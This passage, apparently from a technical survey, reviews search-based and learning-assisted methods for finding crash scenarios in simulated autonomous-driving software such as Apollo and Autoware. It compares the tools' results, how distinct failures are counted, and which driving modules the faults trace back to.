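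Even that figure is hard to interpret, because Causal-Fuzzer's search rewards the same combinations that Tang and colleagues count afterwards. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning agents, avoids this by steering the search with one measure and counting distinct failures with another. The count also depends heavily on the number of violations. Random testing found only 7.5 violations on average, but 5.6 of them counted as distinct.

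### First conflicts, then collisions

*From Conflicts to Collisions* (February 2026) keeps AV-Fuzzer's genetic algorithm but changes what it searches for. A *conflict* occurs when two vehicles reach the same place within 3 seconds of each other, and the time between their arrivals is the *conflict time*. A conflict time of zero is a collision. Conflicts are far more common than near misses, with an average of three in the initial random scenarios. The method first breeds scenarios with many conflicts and then tries to turn those conflicts into collisions.

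A chromosome contains one speed and one lane action per second for each NPC vehicle. In the first stage, the fitness of a scenario is simply its number of conflicts:

F_conflict = N

Crossover swaps NPC vehicles between scenarios. Mutation targets *spatial conflicts*, where two vehicles reach the same place between 3 and 15 seconds apart, and changes the NPC vehicle's speed to shorten the interval. If the ego vehicle arrives first, the NPC vehicle drives 1 m/s faster from the start of the run until it reaches that place. If the NPC vehicle arrives first, it drives 1 m/s slower instead. NPC vehicles without such a conflict get a random change of speed or lane.

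Suppose the ego vehicle reaches a merging point after 5 seconds, and an NPC vehicle driving at 10 m/s has 100 m to go. The NPC vehicle arrives after 10 seconds, an interval of 5 seconds. At 11, 12 and 13 m/s, the interval shrinks to 4.1, 3.3 and 2.7 seconds. Three mutations turn a harmless encounter into a conflict, provided the ego vehicle doesn't change speed in response. A score based on the smallest gap between vehicles might not reflect this change if another car was already closer.

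After five generations, the scenario with the most conflicts goes to the second stage, which also lasts five generations. Half the time, the program works on the conflict with the shortest conflict time, and otherwise it picks one at random. If the NPC vehicle reaches the point of conflict first, the program slows it by up to 2 m/s over the conflict time, or by 2 to 6 m/s in the last second. If the ego vehicle reaches it first, the program speeds the NPC vehicle up by up to 3 m/s. When both are in the same lane, the program acts only if the NPC vehicle is in front, because if the NPC vehicle hit the ego vehicle from behind, the crash would usually be the NPC vehicle's fault.

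The second stage scores a scenario by how short its conflict times are:

F_collision = (1/N) × Σ (3 − Δtᵢ) + (3 − Δt_min)

where Δtᵢ is the conflict time of conflict *i* and Δt_min is the shortest one. The first term is an average over all conflicts, and the second gives extra weight to the most dangerous. If a scenario has conflict times of 1 s and 2.5 s, the average is (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25 and the extra term is 3 − 1 = 2, so the score is 3.25.

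Because of the average, the score can rise when a mutation removes a conflict and fall when it adds one. If a mutation removes the 2.5-second conflict and leaves the other unchanged, the score rises to 2 + 2 = 4, although the scenario is no more dangerous. If it adds a conflict of 2.9 seconds, the score falls to 2.87. The second stage can therefore undo part of the first stage's work. The damage seems limited, since the average number of conflicts per scenario still rose from 3 at the start of the search to 12 at the end.

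Chen and colleagues compared the method with AV-Fuzzer and MOSAT on Apollo 7.0. Each run made 1,600 searches on a straight road in San Francisco with two NPC vehicles. The table shows averages over three repeats.

| | Two-stage method | AV-Fuzzer | MOSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 310 | 302 | 266 |
| Types of collision | 11 | 5 | 9 |
| Searches to first collision | 12 | 13 | 7 |
| Searches to find all its types | 1,045 | 699 | 802 |

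The two-stage method and AV-Fuzzer found almost the same number of collisions, but the two-stage method found more than twice as many types. Its three runs found 9, 12 and 11 types, so its worst run did better than AV-Fuzzer's best, which found 6. Its lead over MOSAT is less certain, because MOSAT found 10 types in its best run. MOSAT also found its first collision soonest, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its ready-made series of manoeuvres. They think these also limited the variety of crashes it could find later.

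The two-stage method still found new types of crash late in the search. Around step 1,200 it found three in quick succession, all from one parent scenario. An NPC vehicle in that scenario changed lane and then drove straight on, conflicting with the ego vehicle at several places and times, and mutating different conflicts led to different crashes.

Chen and colleagues tested the parts of their method by removing them in turn. Without the conflict search, the method found 7 types in 197 collisions. When they also replaced the targeted mutations with random ones, it found 4 types in 123 collisions. Both parts make the search more productive, but the ablation is weaker evidence that they increase variety, because the number of types fell roughly in proportion to the number of collisions. The full method and both reduced versions found about one type for every 28 to 31 collisions, whereas AV-Fuzzer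 found one for every 60.

A second comparison, using the full San Francisco map and three NPC vehicles, was with LeGEND, which builds scenarios from accident reports with the help of a language model. The two-stage method found an average of 13 types in 178 collisions, and LeGEND found 11 in 110. LeGEND reached its first collision after 11 searches, compared with 20 for the two-stage method. Chen and colleagues don't claim that their method is superior, since LeGEND might do better with more varied accident reports.

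### What counts as a different crash

These rankings depend on how researchers sort crashes into types. Chen and colleagues sorted them by eye, according to the vehicles' paths and actions, and published a video of each type. In one of the three late types, an NPC vehicle starts to merge into the ego vehicle's lane, then aborts the merge, and the ego vehicle hits it. In another, an NPC vehicle pulls out around a stopped car and stays slower than the ego vehicle, which hits it from behind. In both cases the ego vehicle fails to slow down in time for a car moving into its lane, so an engineer who sorted crashes by the fault in Apollo might count them as one type.

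BehAVExplor's developers also sorted the violations themselves, but by the ego vehicle's behaviour and the reason for the failure. Neither paper reports a blind check, in which someone sorts the crashes without knowing which tool produced them.

Automatic rules apply the same standard to every tool, but someone still has to choose it. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), the AutoFuzz paper, treats two violations as distinct if a large enough share of their scenario fields differ by a large enough amount, and lets the user set both thresholds. A search could meet this rule by changing details that had nothing to do with the crash. Huai and colleagues cluster collisions by eight features at the moment of impact, including the ego vehicle's location and the side on which the collision occurred. The same fault at two junctions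 may therefore count twice. They also tried k-means clustering, but it produced poor groups.

Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, show how much the rule for telling failures apart can change the number found. They tested two simple driving controllers in HighwayEnv, a two-dimensional simulator. When they compared the vehicles' relative positions and speeds just before impact, they counted about 200 unique failures per controller. They then described each run as a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking and a collision, and grouped runs whose sequences needed few edits to match, which reduced the 200 failures to about 12 groups. This grouping, too, depended on human judgement, because they tuned it to match about 100 scenarios they had labelled by hand.

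The choice of rule also affected their comparison of search methods. A genetic algorithm that varied the starting conditions found 31% more failures than random variation on one of the two controllers, but it found only about 10% more groups across both, and that difference was not statistically significant.

A tool that finds more crashes has more chances to find rare types, even if its search is no more varied. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) corrects for this by drawing equally large random samples of failures from every tool before measuring their variety. For the LeGEND comparison, this would mean sampling 110 of the two-stage method's 178 collisions. A type with only one collision would have a 62% chance of being in the sample. If three of the 13 types were that rare, the expected number of types in the sample would fall to about 11.9,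 compared with LeGEND's 11.

A count of crash types also doesn't show how evenly the crashes are spread among them. Suppose two tools each find 100 crashes of four types. One finds 25 of each type, and the other finds 97 of one type and one of each of the others. *Entropy*, which measures evenness on a scale from 0 to 1, is 1 for the first tool and 0.12 for the second. *SimFusion* (2026) reports both entropy and the share of failure clusters that each tool reached. Its method had the highest entropy in a cut-in scenario for Autoware, but another method scored higher in an emergency braking scenario.

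Counts from different papers are therefore not comparable, which may be why MOSAT's totals range from 6 to 11 types. A ranking is more convincing if it holds when other researchers use a different definition. AV-Fuzzer's low ranking for variety holds under Lu and colleagues' stricter definition, where it also found fewer than half as many patterns as BehAVExplor. The two-stage method's lead over MOSAT has not yet been confirmed under a different definition, and merging two pairs of similar types could erase it.

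## Reducing the number of simulations with learned predictors and language models

Simulation takes up most of the running time of all the searches described so far. AV-Fuzzer completed only about 167 runs in ten hours. Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues (2023), in *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing*, report 1.2 minutes for an emergency braking test and 19 seconds for an automated parking test, or 500 and about 1,900 runs in ten hours. Detailed physics can make the number much lower. In *SimFusion*, a search on a motion planner in the BeamNG simulator completed an average of only 70 scenarios in six hours, too few for a genetic algorithm with a population of 50 to finish its second generation.

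A *surrogate model* is a cheap learned predictor of the fitness score, which the search uses in place of some simulations. A typical search with a surrogate works like this:

1. Simulate a first set of scenarios and record how each one turned out.
2. Train the predictor on these results, with the genes of each scenario as its input.
3. Create many new candidates by crossover and mutation.
4. Predict the outcome of every candidate, and simulate only the most promising ones.
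5. Add the new results to the training data and go back to step 2.

Suppose 10 out of 100 new candidates would make the driving system fail. The predictor flags 80% of these failures but also 20% of the 90 harmless scenarios, so the search simulates 8 + 18 = 26 candidates and finds 8 failures. That is about three simulations per failure, compared with ten if the search simulated every candidate.

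Of the 14 papers that Nejati and colleagues reviewed, three filtered candidates in this way. Seven searched with the predictor alone and ran the real system only to check the resulting tests. The other four trained several predictors and simulated a scenario only when the predictions differed too much.

### Errors that hide failures

A false alarm uses one simulation, and the result helps to correct the predictor. A missed failure is worse because the search never runs the simulation that would reveal the mistake. If the predictor is wrong about a whole group of scenarios, the search may never simulate any of them.

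Such mistakes are likely in driving because a small change can turn a safe run into a crash, and a further small change can make it safe again. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles*, the AutoFuzz paper, describes an ego vehicle turning right behind a slowing car that hides a pedestrian. If the car ahead drives at 3 m/s, the ego vehicle hits the pedestrian. There is no collision if the car ahead drives at 4 m/s, because the pedestrian comes into view earlier, or at 2 m/s, because the ego vehicle is slow enough to stop. A predictor trained only on the runs at 2 and 4 m/s would probably predict no collision at 3 m/s.

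*SimFusion* reports a case where a surrogate made a search worse. The surrogate predicted each scenario's fitness with an error margin, and if the whole range was on one side of the pass/fail threshold, the search used the prediction instead of running the simulation. In a cut-in test of Autoware Mini, a Python version of Autoware, this search evaluated an average of 825 candidates per run, compared with 320 for a search that simulated everything. However, it found only 88 failures, compared with 129 for the full-simulation search, and its individual runs found between 15 and 125.

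The margin came from the predictor's mean absolute error, which may be part of the problem. If the margin equals that error and the errors are normally distributed, the true value falls outside the margin about 42% of the time. However, only some of these errors change a verdict, and in two other tests the same kind of surrogate more than doubled the number of failures found.

### Decision trees and support vector machines

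A predictor can also guide the search. In 2018 Nejati and three other researchers combined NSGA-II, the Pareto-based genetic algorithm, with *decision trees*. A decision tree sorts scenarios with a series of yes/no questions, such as whether the ego vehicle starts at more than 40 km/h, and so divides the search space into boxes. The method runs NSGA-II for a while, fits a tree to all the results, and restarts the search inside the boxes with the most failures.

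Nejati and a different group of colleagues later repeated the experiment on another driving function. In both tests, a pedestrian crosses the ego vehicle's path.

| | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Function under test | emergency braking | automated parking |
| Search time per run | 24 hours | 5 hours |
| Distinct failures, NSGA-II alone | 411 | 639 |
| Distinct failures, with decision trees | 731 | 1,733 |
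| Ratio | 1.8 | 2.7 |

(A five-hour run allowed only about 1,000 simulations, so the replication's totals must combine several of its ten runs.)

The replication confirmed the main result but did not fully confirm two others. In both studies the tree version started with a larger *hypervolume*, a measure of how much of the range of possible scores the Pareto front covers, but in the replication this lead disappeared by the end. The trees also spread the solutions more evenly along the front in the original study, but made almost no difference in the replication.

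The ratio of 2.7 is also a poor measure of variety, because two failures counted as distinct if a single input value differed, even if the change only moved the pedestrian by a centimetre. A method that concentrates on boxes already known to contain failures will do well under this rule even if it keeps finding the same crash. Nejati and colleagues acknowledge that small variations may reveal essentially the same failure. The AutoFuzz experiments applied a stricter rule to one left-turn scenario, and only 10% to 42% of the violations found by three older methods, including the decision-tree version, counted as unique.

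Nejati and colleagues also re-examined ARIsTEO, a surrogate-based tool they had entered in a yearly competition for testing control models. Some of its early successes came from set-up mistakes. In 2020 it found a violation of one requirement in all 50 trials, using a single simulation each time, because someone had reversed a subtraction. In 2021 and 2022, with the requirement corrected and longer simulations, it found no violation in any trial.

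A decision tree describes some failure regions poorly. For example, a car and a pedestrian collide if they reach the same point at about the same time, so the failures form a diagonal band in a plot of the car's arrival time against the pedestrian's. If both times run from 0 to 1 and a crash needs a difference below 0.1, the band covers 19% of the square, but the smallest box that contains it is the whole square. A tree can approximate the band with many small boxes, but that takes more data.

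Sorokin and Kerscher (2024), in *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines*, replace the tree with a support vector machine, which can learn curved boundaries. After each round of NSGA-II, the program trains this classifier on all results so far, samples 30 random scenarios from the region where it predicts failures, and simulates them. The best failing scenarios start the next round. The program still simulates every candidate, so the gain comes entirely from choosing better ones.

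In 1,000 simulations of an automated parking system, this method found an average of 93 distinct failures, compared with 69 for the decision-tree version and 28 for random search. Sorokin and Kerscher counted failures as distinct only if their fitness values fell into different cells of a grid, so tiny changes were less likely to produce failures that counted as distinct. But the test was small, with three search variables and a car that never drove faster than 3 m/s. Sorokin and Kerscher warn that the classifier may guide the search less well if a system fails on only a few inputs, because it would have little to learn from.

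### AutoFuzz and SimADFuzz

AutoFuzz trains a small neural network after every generation to estimate how likely a scenario is to cause a violation, and simulates the candidates with the highest estimates. Before simulating them, it calculates which changes to the genes of the less certain candidates would raise their estimates, and makes those changes in small steps, correcting any step that would break a constraint. The network may wrongly rate the changed scenarios as dangerous, so the simulation is still needed.

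The main experiments tested a camera-based end-to-end controller in CARLA. In each of four traffic situations, AutoFuzz found 10% to 39% more unique violations than the best rival method, averaged over six runs. On Apollo 6.0, it found 76 unique collisions in 240 simulations of a left turn at a junction, while the best rival found 51 and AV-Fuzzer found 16. The best rival also used neural networks and discarded near-duplicates, so a duplicate filter alone can't explain AutoFuzz's lead. AV-Fuzzer had no such filter, so the comparison with it is less informative.

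The AutoFuzz paper also tests whether the violations are useful for repairing the controller. For each of four situations, 200 scenarios in which the controller had crashed were split in half, and one half was set aside. A rule-based controller with perfect knowledge of the surrounding traffic drove the other half and completed between 47 and 91 of the 100 without a violation. The camera images from those successful drives served as extra training data for the original controller. After retraining, it passed 75 to 100 of the 100 scenarios that had been set aside.

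This shows that the controller could learn from the violations. But the old controller had failed all the held-out scenarios, which came from the same four situations as the training data. The test could therefore only show improvement, not detect new failures in scenarios that the controller used to pass.

*SimADFuzz* (Yang, Zhou and Chen, 2024) uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, because it can process a whole run as a sequence. The transformer estimates the probability of a violation from the position, speed, acceleration and heading of every vehicle over time. NSGA-II uses this estimate to choose parents, together with other scores such as the smallest distance. The transformer needs a recording of the finished run, so it replaces part of the fitness function, but every scenario it scores must still be simulated.

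Yang and colleagues tested the end-to-end system InterFuser in CARLA for six hours with each tool. SimADFuzz found 35 unique violations, TM-Fuzzer 26, DriveFuzz 18 and AV-Fuzzer 3. Of SimADFuzz's 35 violations, only four were collisions, 20 were illegal lane crossings, and 11 were cases where the ego vehicle got stuck. Violations counted as unique if they happened at different places or times, which favours tools that send the ego vehicle along new routes. SimADFuzz covered 61% of the map, while AV-Fuzzer, which never changes the route, covered 3%.

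A fairer test compares SimADFuzz with a version of itself that selects and mutates at random. In three hours, the full tool found 24 violations and the random version found 14. Yang and colleagues report no repeated runs for either comparison, so chance may account for part of the difference.

### Language models as scenario writers

A language model can supply a general idea of how accidents happen, which a genetic algorithm lacks. Before the search starts, *LeGEND* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613) 20 American accident reports from 2005 to 2007. The model first reduces each report to a list of what each vehicle did to which other vehicle, then converts the list into a template with starting positions and manoeuvres but no numbers. The vehicle that did the least to cause the accident becomes the ego vehicle. A genetic algorithm then searches for the most dangerous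 speeds, positions and timings.

GPT-4 was less reliable with numbers than with the order of events. For example, it might let one car start anywhere from 0 to 5 m along a lane and another from 5 to 10 m, so the two could overlap. LeGEND therefore checks the model's ranges against fixed rules and uses standard values if they fail. The model also sometimes added actions that the report did not mention.

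The table shows results on Apollo 7.0 with 1,400 simulations per method and five repeats. In the one-step version, GPT-4 writes the template directly from the report.

| | LeGEND | One-step version | AV-Fuzzer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 96 | 28 | 297 | 64 |
| Types of collision | 11 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Seconds per scenario | 32.1 | 31.9 | 46.6 | 46.2 |

AV-Fuzzer found three times as many collisions as LeGEND but far fewer types. Some of this difference was unavoidable, because AV-Fuzzer ran on one road with a fixed number of NPC vehicles, while LeGEND could vary both. LeGEND also had to divide its simulations among 20 templates, or only 70 each if split evenly, which may be why it found fewer collisions. Comparing LeGEND with its one-step version is more informative, since both started from the same reports. This comparison suggests the intermediate list matters a lot, at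 least with GPT-4.

Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, replace crossover and mutation with language models. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano, called the student, writes ten scenarios at a time. Each scenario gives each of two NPC vehicles a target speed and a position around the ego vehicle for each of six ten-second steps, using the same nine-rectangle grid as PAFOT. The student's prompt includes the results of the last ten runs. A larger model, gpt-5-mini, is the teacher. The program calls it when the collision rate or the average time to a collision has neither reached its target nor improved, and passes its advice to the student. The advice might be to make one car cut in more sharply while the other blocks the way out.

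Ghazal and colleagues compared Teach-to-Crash with PAFOT's genetic algorithm and with ChatScene, which uses a language model to turn descriptions into scenarios but gives the model no feedback from the simulator. They ran each method ten times in each of two set-ups, with CARLA's traffic manager driving the ego vehicle. The table shows averages over both set-ups.

| | Teach-to-Crash | PAFOT | ChatScene |
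|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios ending in a collision | 90.8% | 79.1% | 64.0% |
| Time from start to collision | 18.3 s | 23.7 s | 30.3 s |
| Collisions per simulated hour | 136 | 179 | under 46 |

PAFOT's figure in the last row, which suggests that it is more productive, looks too high. In the second set-up, Ghazal and colleagues report 197 collisions per simulated hour for PAFOT, or one every 18 seconds, but they also report that its collisions came an average of 25 seconds after the start. If a run ends at its first collision, that allows at most 144 per hour, and runs without a collision would lower the number further. Teach-to-Crash averaged 145 in the same set-up, so PAFOT's genetic algorithm may not be more productive.

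The results also give little support for the teacher. In the first set-up, 78% of the scenarios and 77% of the collisions came from batches with the teacher's advice. Scenarios ended in a collision 90.8% of the time with advice and 92.6% without. The program calls the teacher when the search is going badly, which could hide a benefit. There was also little room for improvement, since about nine in ten scenarios ended in a collision even without advice. The earlier tests of PAFOT also showed that the traffic manager is easy to crash.

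### Choosing between a cheap and an expensive simulator

Another way to save time is to run some scenarios in a simpler simulator. *Multi-fidelity search* combines a fast simulator, which may skip the sensors and simplify the physics, with a slow, detailed one. A simple method is to screen all candidates in the fast simulator and repeat the promising ones in the slow one, but this misses any failure that the fast simulator can't reproduce.

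*SimFusion* predicts whether a fast simulator and a slower, more detailed one would give the same verdict on a scenario. It ran 592 scenarios in both and trained a classifier for each test on whether the verdicts matched. During the search, a scenario goes to the fast simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and otherwise to the slow one. Agreement should be easier to learn than the driving system's behaviour, because the classifier only has to recognise where the extra detail could change the verdict.

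The tests covered emergency braking and a cut-in with Autoware Mini, and a highway lane change with the FrenetiX motion planner. The table shows the number of failures the slow simulator confirmed per search, averaged over six searches.

| Test | Hours | Fast simulator only | Slow simulator only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 3 | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Cut-in | 2.5 | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
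| Highway | 6 | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

SimFusion found the most failures in all three tests, but it still missed some. When the researchers reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator, 20% of those from the braking test and 16% of those from the highway test failed in the slow simulator.

The classifier may also contribute less than the table suggests. In another experiment, a version of the program chose between the simulators at random. SimFusion found only 17% more failures than this version with Autoware Mini and 22% more with FrenetiX. For the highway test, that implies about 36 failures with random choice, compared with 16 for the slow simulator alone. Most of the gain on that test seems to come from running part of the search in a faster simulator.

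### What the budgets leave out

None of these comparisons counts money. They limit simulations or hours, and they treat the cost of the predictor or language model differently.

| Method | Budget per run | Training and model costs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 5 or 24 hours | included in the time |
| Support vector machines | 1,000 simulations | training runs included, computing time not counted |
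| AutoFuzz | 1,200 simulations in the main tests | training runs included, computing time not counted |
| SimADFuzz | 6 hours | 1,000 training runs apparently extra |
| LeGEND | 1,400 simulations | model calls included in the time per scenario |
| Teach-to-Crash | up to 450 scenarios | model response time not counted |
| SimFusion | 2.5 to 6 hours | extra, but added in a separate calculation |

For AutoFuzz, the omission hardly matters. Creating a generation of about 50 scenarios takes about ten seconds, while simulating them at 40 seconds each takes over half an hour. For SimADFuzz, it could matter a lot. Its 1,000 training runs lasted up to two minutes each, for a total of up to 33 hours of simulated driving, while the search they supported lasted six hours.

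SimFusion reports enough timing data to work out when training saves time overall. In the braking test, the search took 44 seconds per failure, compared with 142 for the slow simulator alone. Collecting the training data took another 7.4 hours. SimFusion spreads this time over six searches, which raises the figure to 62 seconds per failure. With only one search, it would be about 152 seconds, longer than with the slow simulator alone. With two, it would be 98. A team that tests the same software repeatedly would therefore save time, but an update to the driving system can change where the simulators agree, and the team may then have to collect some of the training data again.

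## Flaws found in driving software

To find out which part of the driving system, if any, was at fault in a simulated crash, researchers compare the simulator's record of the scene with each part's output at the same moment. Li and colleagues did this for the crashes AV-Fuzzer found in Apollo 3.5, putting the simulator's view next to Apollo's display of detected vehicles, predicted paths and planned route. They traced the five types of crash to weaknesses in perception, prediction and planning.

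### Perception: two cars detected as one

Only one of the five types starts with a perception error. A slow car is ahead of the ego vehicle in the same lane, and a second car tries to merge into that lane. While these two cars are side by side, Apollo detects them as a single vehicle and places it in the adjacent lane. The ego vehicle's lane then seems free, so the ego vehicle keeps accelerating until it is too late to stop. Li and colleagues suggest that a more accurate detection network could prevent such crashes.

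These searches may miss flaws in perception, because many of them bypass it. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, switched off Apollo's sensors and gave it the true positions of all vehicles, because the software that links Apollo to CARLA produced data errors and long delays. A search with this set-up can only find faults in the modules that come after perception.

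### Prediction: cars that move when Apollo expects them not to

In the missed cut-in, an NPC vehicle approaches the ego vehicle fast from behind, overtakes it and pulls in just ahead. Apollo detects the NPC vehicle while it is still behind but doesn't predict that it will cut in, so the ego vehicle keeps its speed and hits it from behind. Human drivers often notice the early signs of such a manoeuvre and brake sooner.

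Li and colleagues found a similar case among the accident reports that companies file with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. In Fremont, a Tesla Model 3 tried to overtake a Pony.AI test car and merge into its lane. The test car failed to recognise the Tesla's intention, which led to a rear-end collision. The accident shows that the situation occurs on real roads, but it does not show that Pony.AI's software had the same fault as Apollo. Li and colleagues write that two of their five types resemble accidents in these reports, but they describe only this one.

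In another type of crash, an NPC vehicle drifts slowly into the lane of a fast-moving ego vehicle. Just before one such crash, Apollo's prediction put the NPC vehicle's speed at 0 m/s, while the simulator recorded 4.56 m/s (about 16 km/h). Apollo predicted no path into the ego vehicle's lane, so the ego vehicle did not slow down. In another case, the predicted path was correct, but the planner accelerated the ego vehicle to overtake across it. Correcting the speed estimate would therefore fix only one of the two causes of this type of crash.

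A prediction fault can also make the ego vehicle too cautious. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug from Apollo's public repair history in which the ego vehicle stayed behind an almost stationary car, although it had room to overtake. Apollo was supposed to discard predicted lane changes for cars close to the ego vehicle, but the code discarded every predicted path within a set distance, including the correct one. The prediction module then selected a remaining path that would obstruct overtaking. The repair added a condition that limits the filter to lane changes. The prediction module has more than 29,000 lines of code, so knowing only that the fault was in prediction would have left most of the work of locating it.

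### Planning: a path that no longer fits the traffic

In the third of AV-Fuzzer's overtaking crashes, the ego vehicle approaches two slow cars and plans one long, curved path around both. The first car speeds up, but the planner keeps its original path, so the ego vehicle drives between two lanes. It then fails to yield to the second car, which has the right of way, and hits it. Apollo's display showed both cars throughout, which rules out a missed detection and suggests the planner was at fault.

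The remaining type is a chain collision. The ego vehicle follows a car that runs into another car and stops almost instantly. Apollo begins to brake at 41 km/h with 7.3 m left, but needs at least 8.75 m to stop. If it brakes at the rate implied by that distance, its speed at impact is

41 × √(1 − 7.3 / 8.75) ≈ 17 km/h

Braking about 0.13 seconds earlier would have prevented the crash. AV-Fuzzer's safety potential is well suited to finding this crash because the car ahead actually stops almost instantly. Li and colleagues suggest steering into the next lane if it is free, which would also be the planner's job.

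Planning is a likely place for faults. In a study of 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware, cited in the DoppelTest paper below, planning accounted for 93 of Apollo's bugs, or 62% of those that affected driving.

### DoppelTest: every vehicle runs Apollo

*Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software* (2023) presents DoppelTest, which focuses on planning. Apollo 7.0 drives every vehicle in the scenario, so a crash can't be blamed on a car driven by something else, as is common in other tests. Huai, Chen and colleagues argue that if two copies of Apollo collide, at least one must have broken a traffic rule or made a poor decision, so the crash reveals a bug.

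Each copy of Apollo already reports its own position, heading and speed. DoppelTest passes this information to the other copies in the form that perception would normally produce. It therefore needs no external simulator, but it cannot find perception faults.

The chromosome has three parts:

- the route and start time of each vehicle
- the route, start time and walking speed of each pedestrian
- the timing of the traffic lights

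Mutation and crossover can also add or remove vehicles and pedestrians. The program never gives conflicting lanes a green light at the same time. NSGA-II selects scenarios using four objectives: a small distance between road users, many different decisions by the vehicles, many pairs of road users with crossing routes, and many violations.

The test oracles check for collisions, running a red light, failing to stop at a stop sign, and failing to produce a route when one exists. Huai and colleagues ran the search for 240 hours on a map of Borregas Avenue in California, which has one junction with traffic lights and one with stop signs. At an average of 47 seconds per scenario, that allows about 18,000 scenarios, of which 165 contained violations. They discarded 42 of these because a pedestrian had walked into a slow vehicle that had the right of way. The pedestrians follow fixed paths and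 ignore traffic, unlike the vehicles.

They sorted the other 123 violations by hand into eight categories.

| Category | What Apollo does | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden change of direction | reacts too late when another road user turns | 41 |
| Rolling stop | slows to about 0.2 m/s at a stop sign but does not stop | 33 |
| Slow obstacle | finds no new path when something moves slowly into its way | 19 |
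| Wrong prediction | misses a conflict because it predicts the wrong path | 12 |
| Unsafe use of the oncoming lane | passes an obstacle and hits a vehicle when moving back | 9 |
| Ignored traffic light | stops on the stop line, then drives off on red | 5 |
| Improper overtaking | tries to pass a vehicle at a junction instead of yielding | 2 |
| Routing failure | finds no route to a lane it could reach | 2 |

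Only three of these categories identify the module at fault: prediction, planning (for the ignored lights) and routing. They contain 19 of the 123 violations. Most of the other violations probably come from planning, which controls when the car stops, yields or overtakes. The cause is less clear for the largest category, because a late reaction to a turning car could start in prediction or planning.

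Huai and colleagues traced the ignored traffic light to how Apollo looks for lights and signs, which is along a reference line that starts at the front of the vehicle. When the light turned yellow, the ego vehicle braked but stopped on top of the stop line. Its front was already past the line, so Apollo no longer considered the light and continued its left turn on red. A police officer confirmed that a driver would get a ticket for this. The proposed fix is to take the vehicle's length into account.

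Another case required three vehicles, each driven by its own copy of Apollo. Vehicle A stood still in its lane, and B moved into the oncoming lane to pass it. When B saw C coming the other way, it stopped on the centre line to yield. C treated B as an obstacle and tried to pass it on the other side of the road, but A was in the way, so C stopped too. B then moved back towards its own lane and hit A, which had started driving and reached 10 m/s. Forbidding Apollo to cross the centre line would prevent this crash, but a car sometimes needs to cross it to get past an obstruction.

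To check their argument about blame, Huai and colleagues also ran random tests with one copy of Apollo and simple traffic moving at constant speed. In 240 hours these tests produced 1,109 collisions, all of them the other vehicle's fault. In 1,097 of them, the other vehicle hit the ego vehicle from behind.

DoppelTest benefits from having every vehicle drive like Apollo, but this also means that none will deliberately squeeze past and brake hard, as AV-Fuzzer's traffic does. DoppelTest is therefore likely to miss faults that appear only around aggressive human drivers.

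### EVITA: searching for interactions

EVITA, the tool in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, also puts several copies of the driving system on the same road, but its search rewards interactions instead of violations. It records an interaction when a vehicle changes its planned path and there is a likely cause nearby, such as another car or a traffic light.

On the map and Apollo version used for DoppelTest, EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 different kinds, while DoppelTest found 30 of four kinds. EVITA also found more violations at traffic lights and stop signs and more cases of speeding. On the motion planner FrenetiX, it again found more kinds of collision on all five road networks.

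The paper sorts collisions by point of impact, relative speed and angle rather than by cause. It links all of them to failed overtaking, so the 14 kinds could come from a few faults in one part of the planner.

The results also only partly support the paper's conclusion that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. On FrenetiX, EVITA had more of both. On Apollo, DoppelTest produced slightly more varied interactions but far fewer kinds of collision. EVITA's wider range of collisions on Apollo may be due to something else in its design, perhaps its preference for scenarios with few vehicles.

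### When several parts go wrong together

The examples so far have fairly clear causes, but many crashes do not. Huang et al. (2026), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, point to error propagation, in which a small failure in an early part of the system only shows up later. For example, a planner may seem faulty when the forecast it received was wrong.

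Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, try to correct for this by judging each part on the information it received:

- **Perception:** compare the detected position and size of each object with the true values.
- **Prediction:** compare the predicted path with the true one, after shifting the true path by perception's error.
- **Planning:** check whether the planned path runs into any detected object's predicted path.
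- **Control:** compare the vehicle's actual movement with the plan.

If perception places a car one metre too far to the left, for example, the program does not treat the same offset in the forecast as a prediction error. It counts only errors that exceed a set tolerance and occur shortly before the crash. It attributes a crash to a single part only if no other part made such an error.

Researchers reran AV-Fuzzer and BehAVExplor, which searches for new behaviour by the ego vehicle, for six hours per starting scenario on Pylot, a modular driving system. The table gives the number of crashes attributed to each part of Pylot.

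| Search | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Control | No single part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 9 | 17 | 23 | 2 | 47 |
| BehAVExplor | 6 | 57 | 9 | 3 | 190 |

About half of the crashes AV-Fuzzer found and 72% of those BehAVExplor found had no single cause. The two searches also exposed different weaknesses in Pylot, so their counts cannot be used to determine which part of it is least reliable.

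An error just before a crash may not have caused it. Wang and colleagues took 100 normal runs and added random errors to one part of the software at a time. Shifting predicted positions by up to half a metre made only 17% of the runs fail. Some crashes with errors in several parts may therefore have had just one cause.

One way to test a suspected cause is to change it and run the scenario again. ROCAS, a tool described in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), does this repeatedly with software settings and physical conditions.

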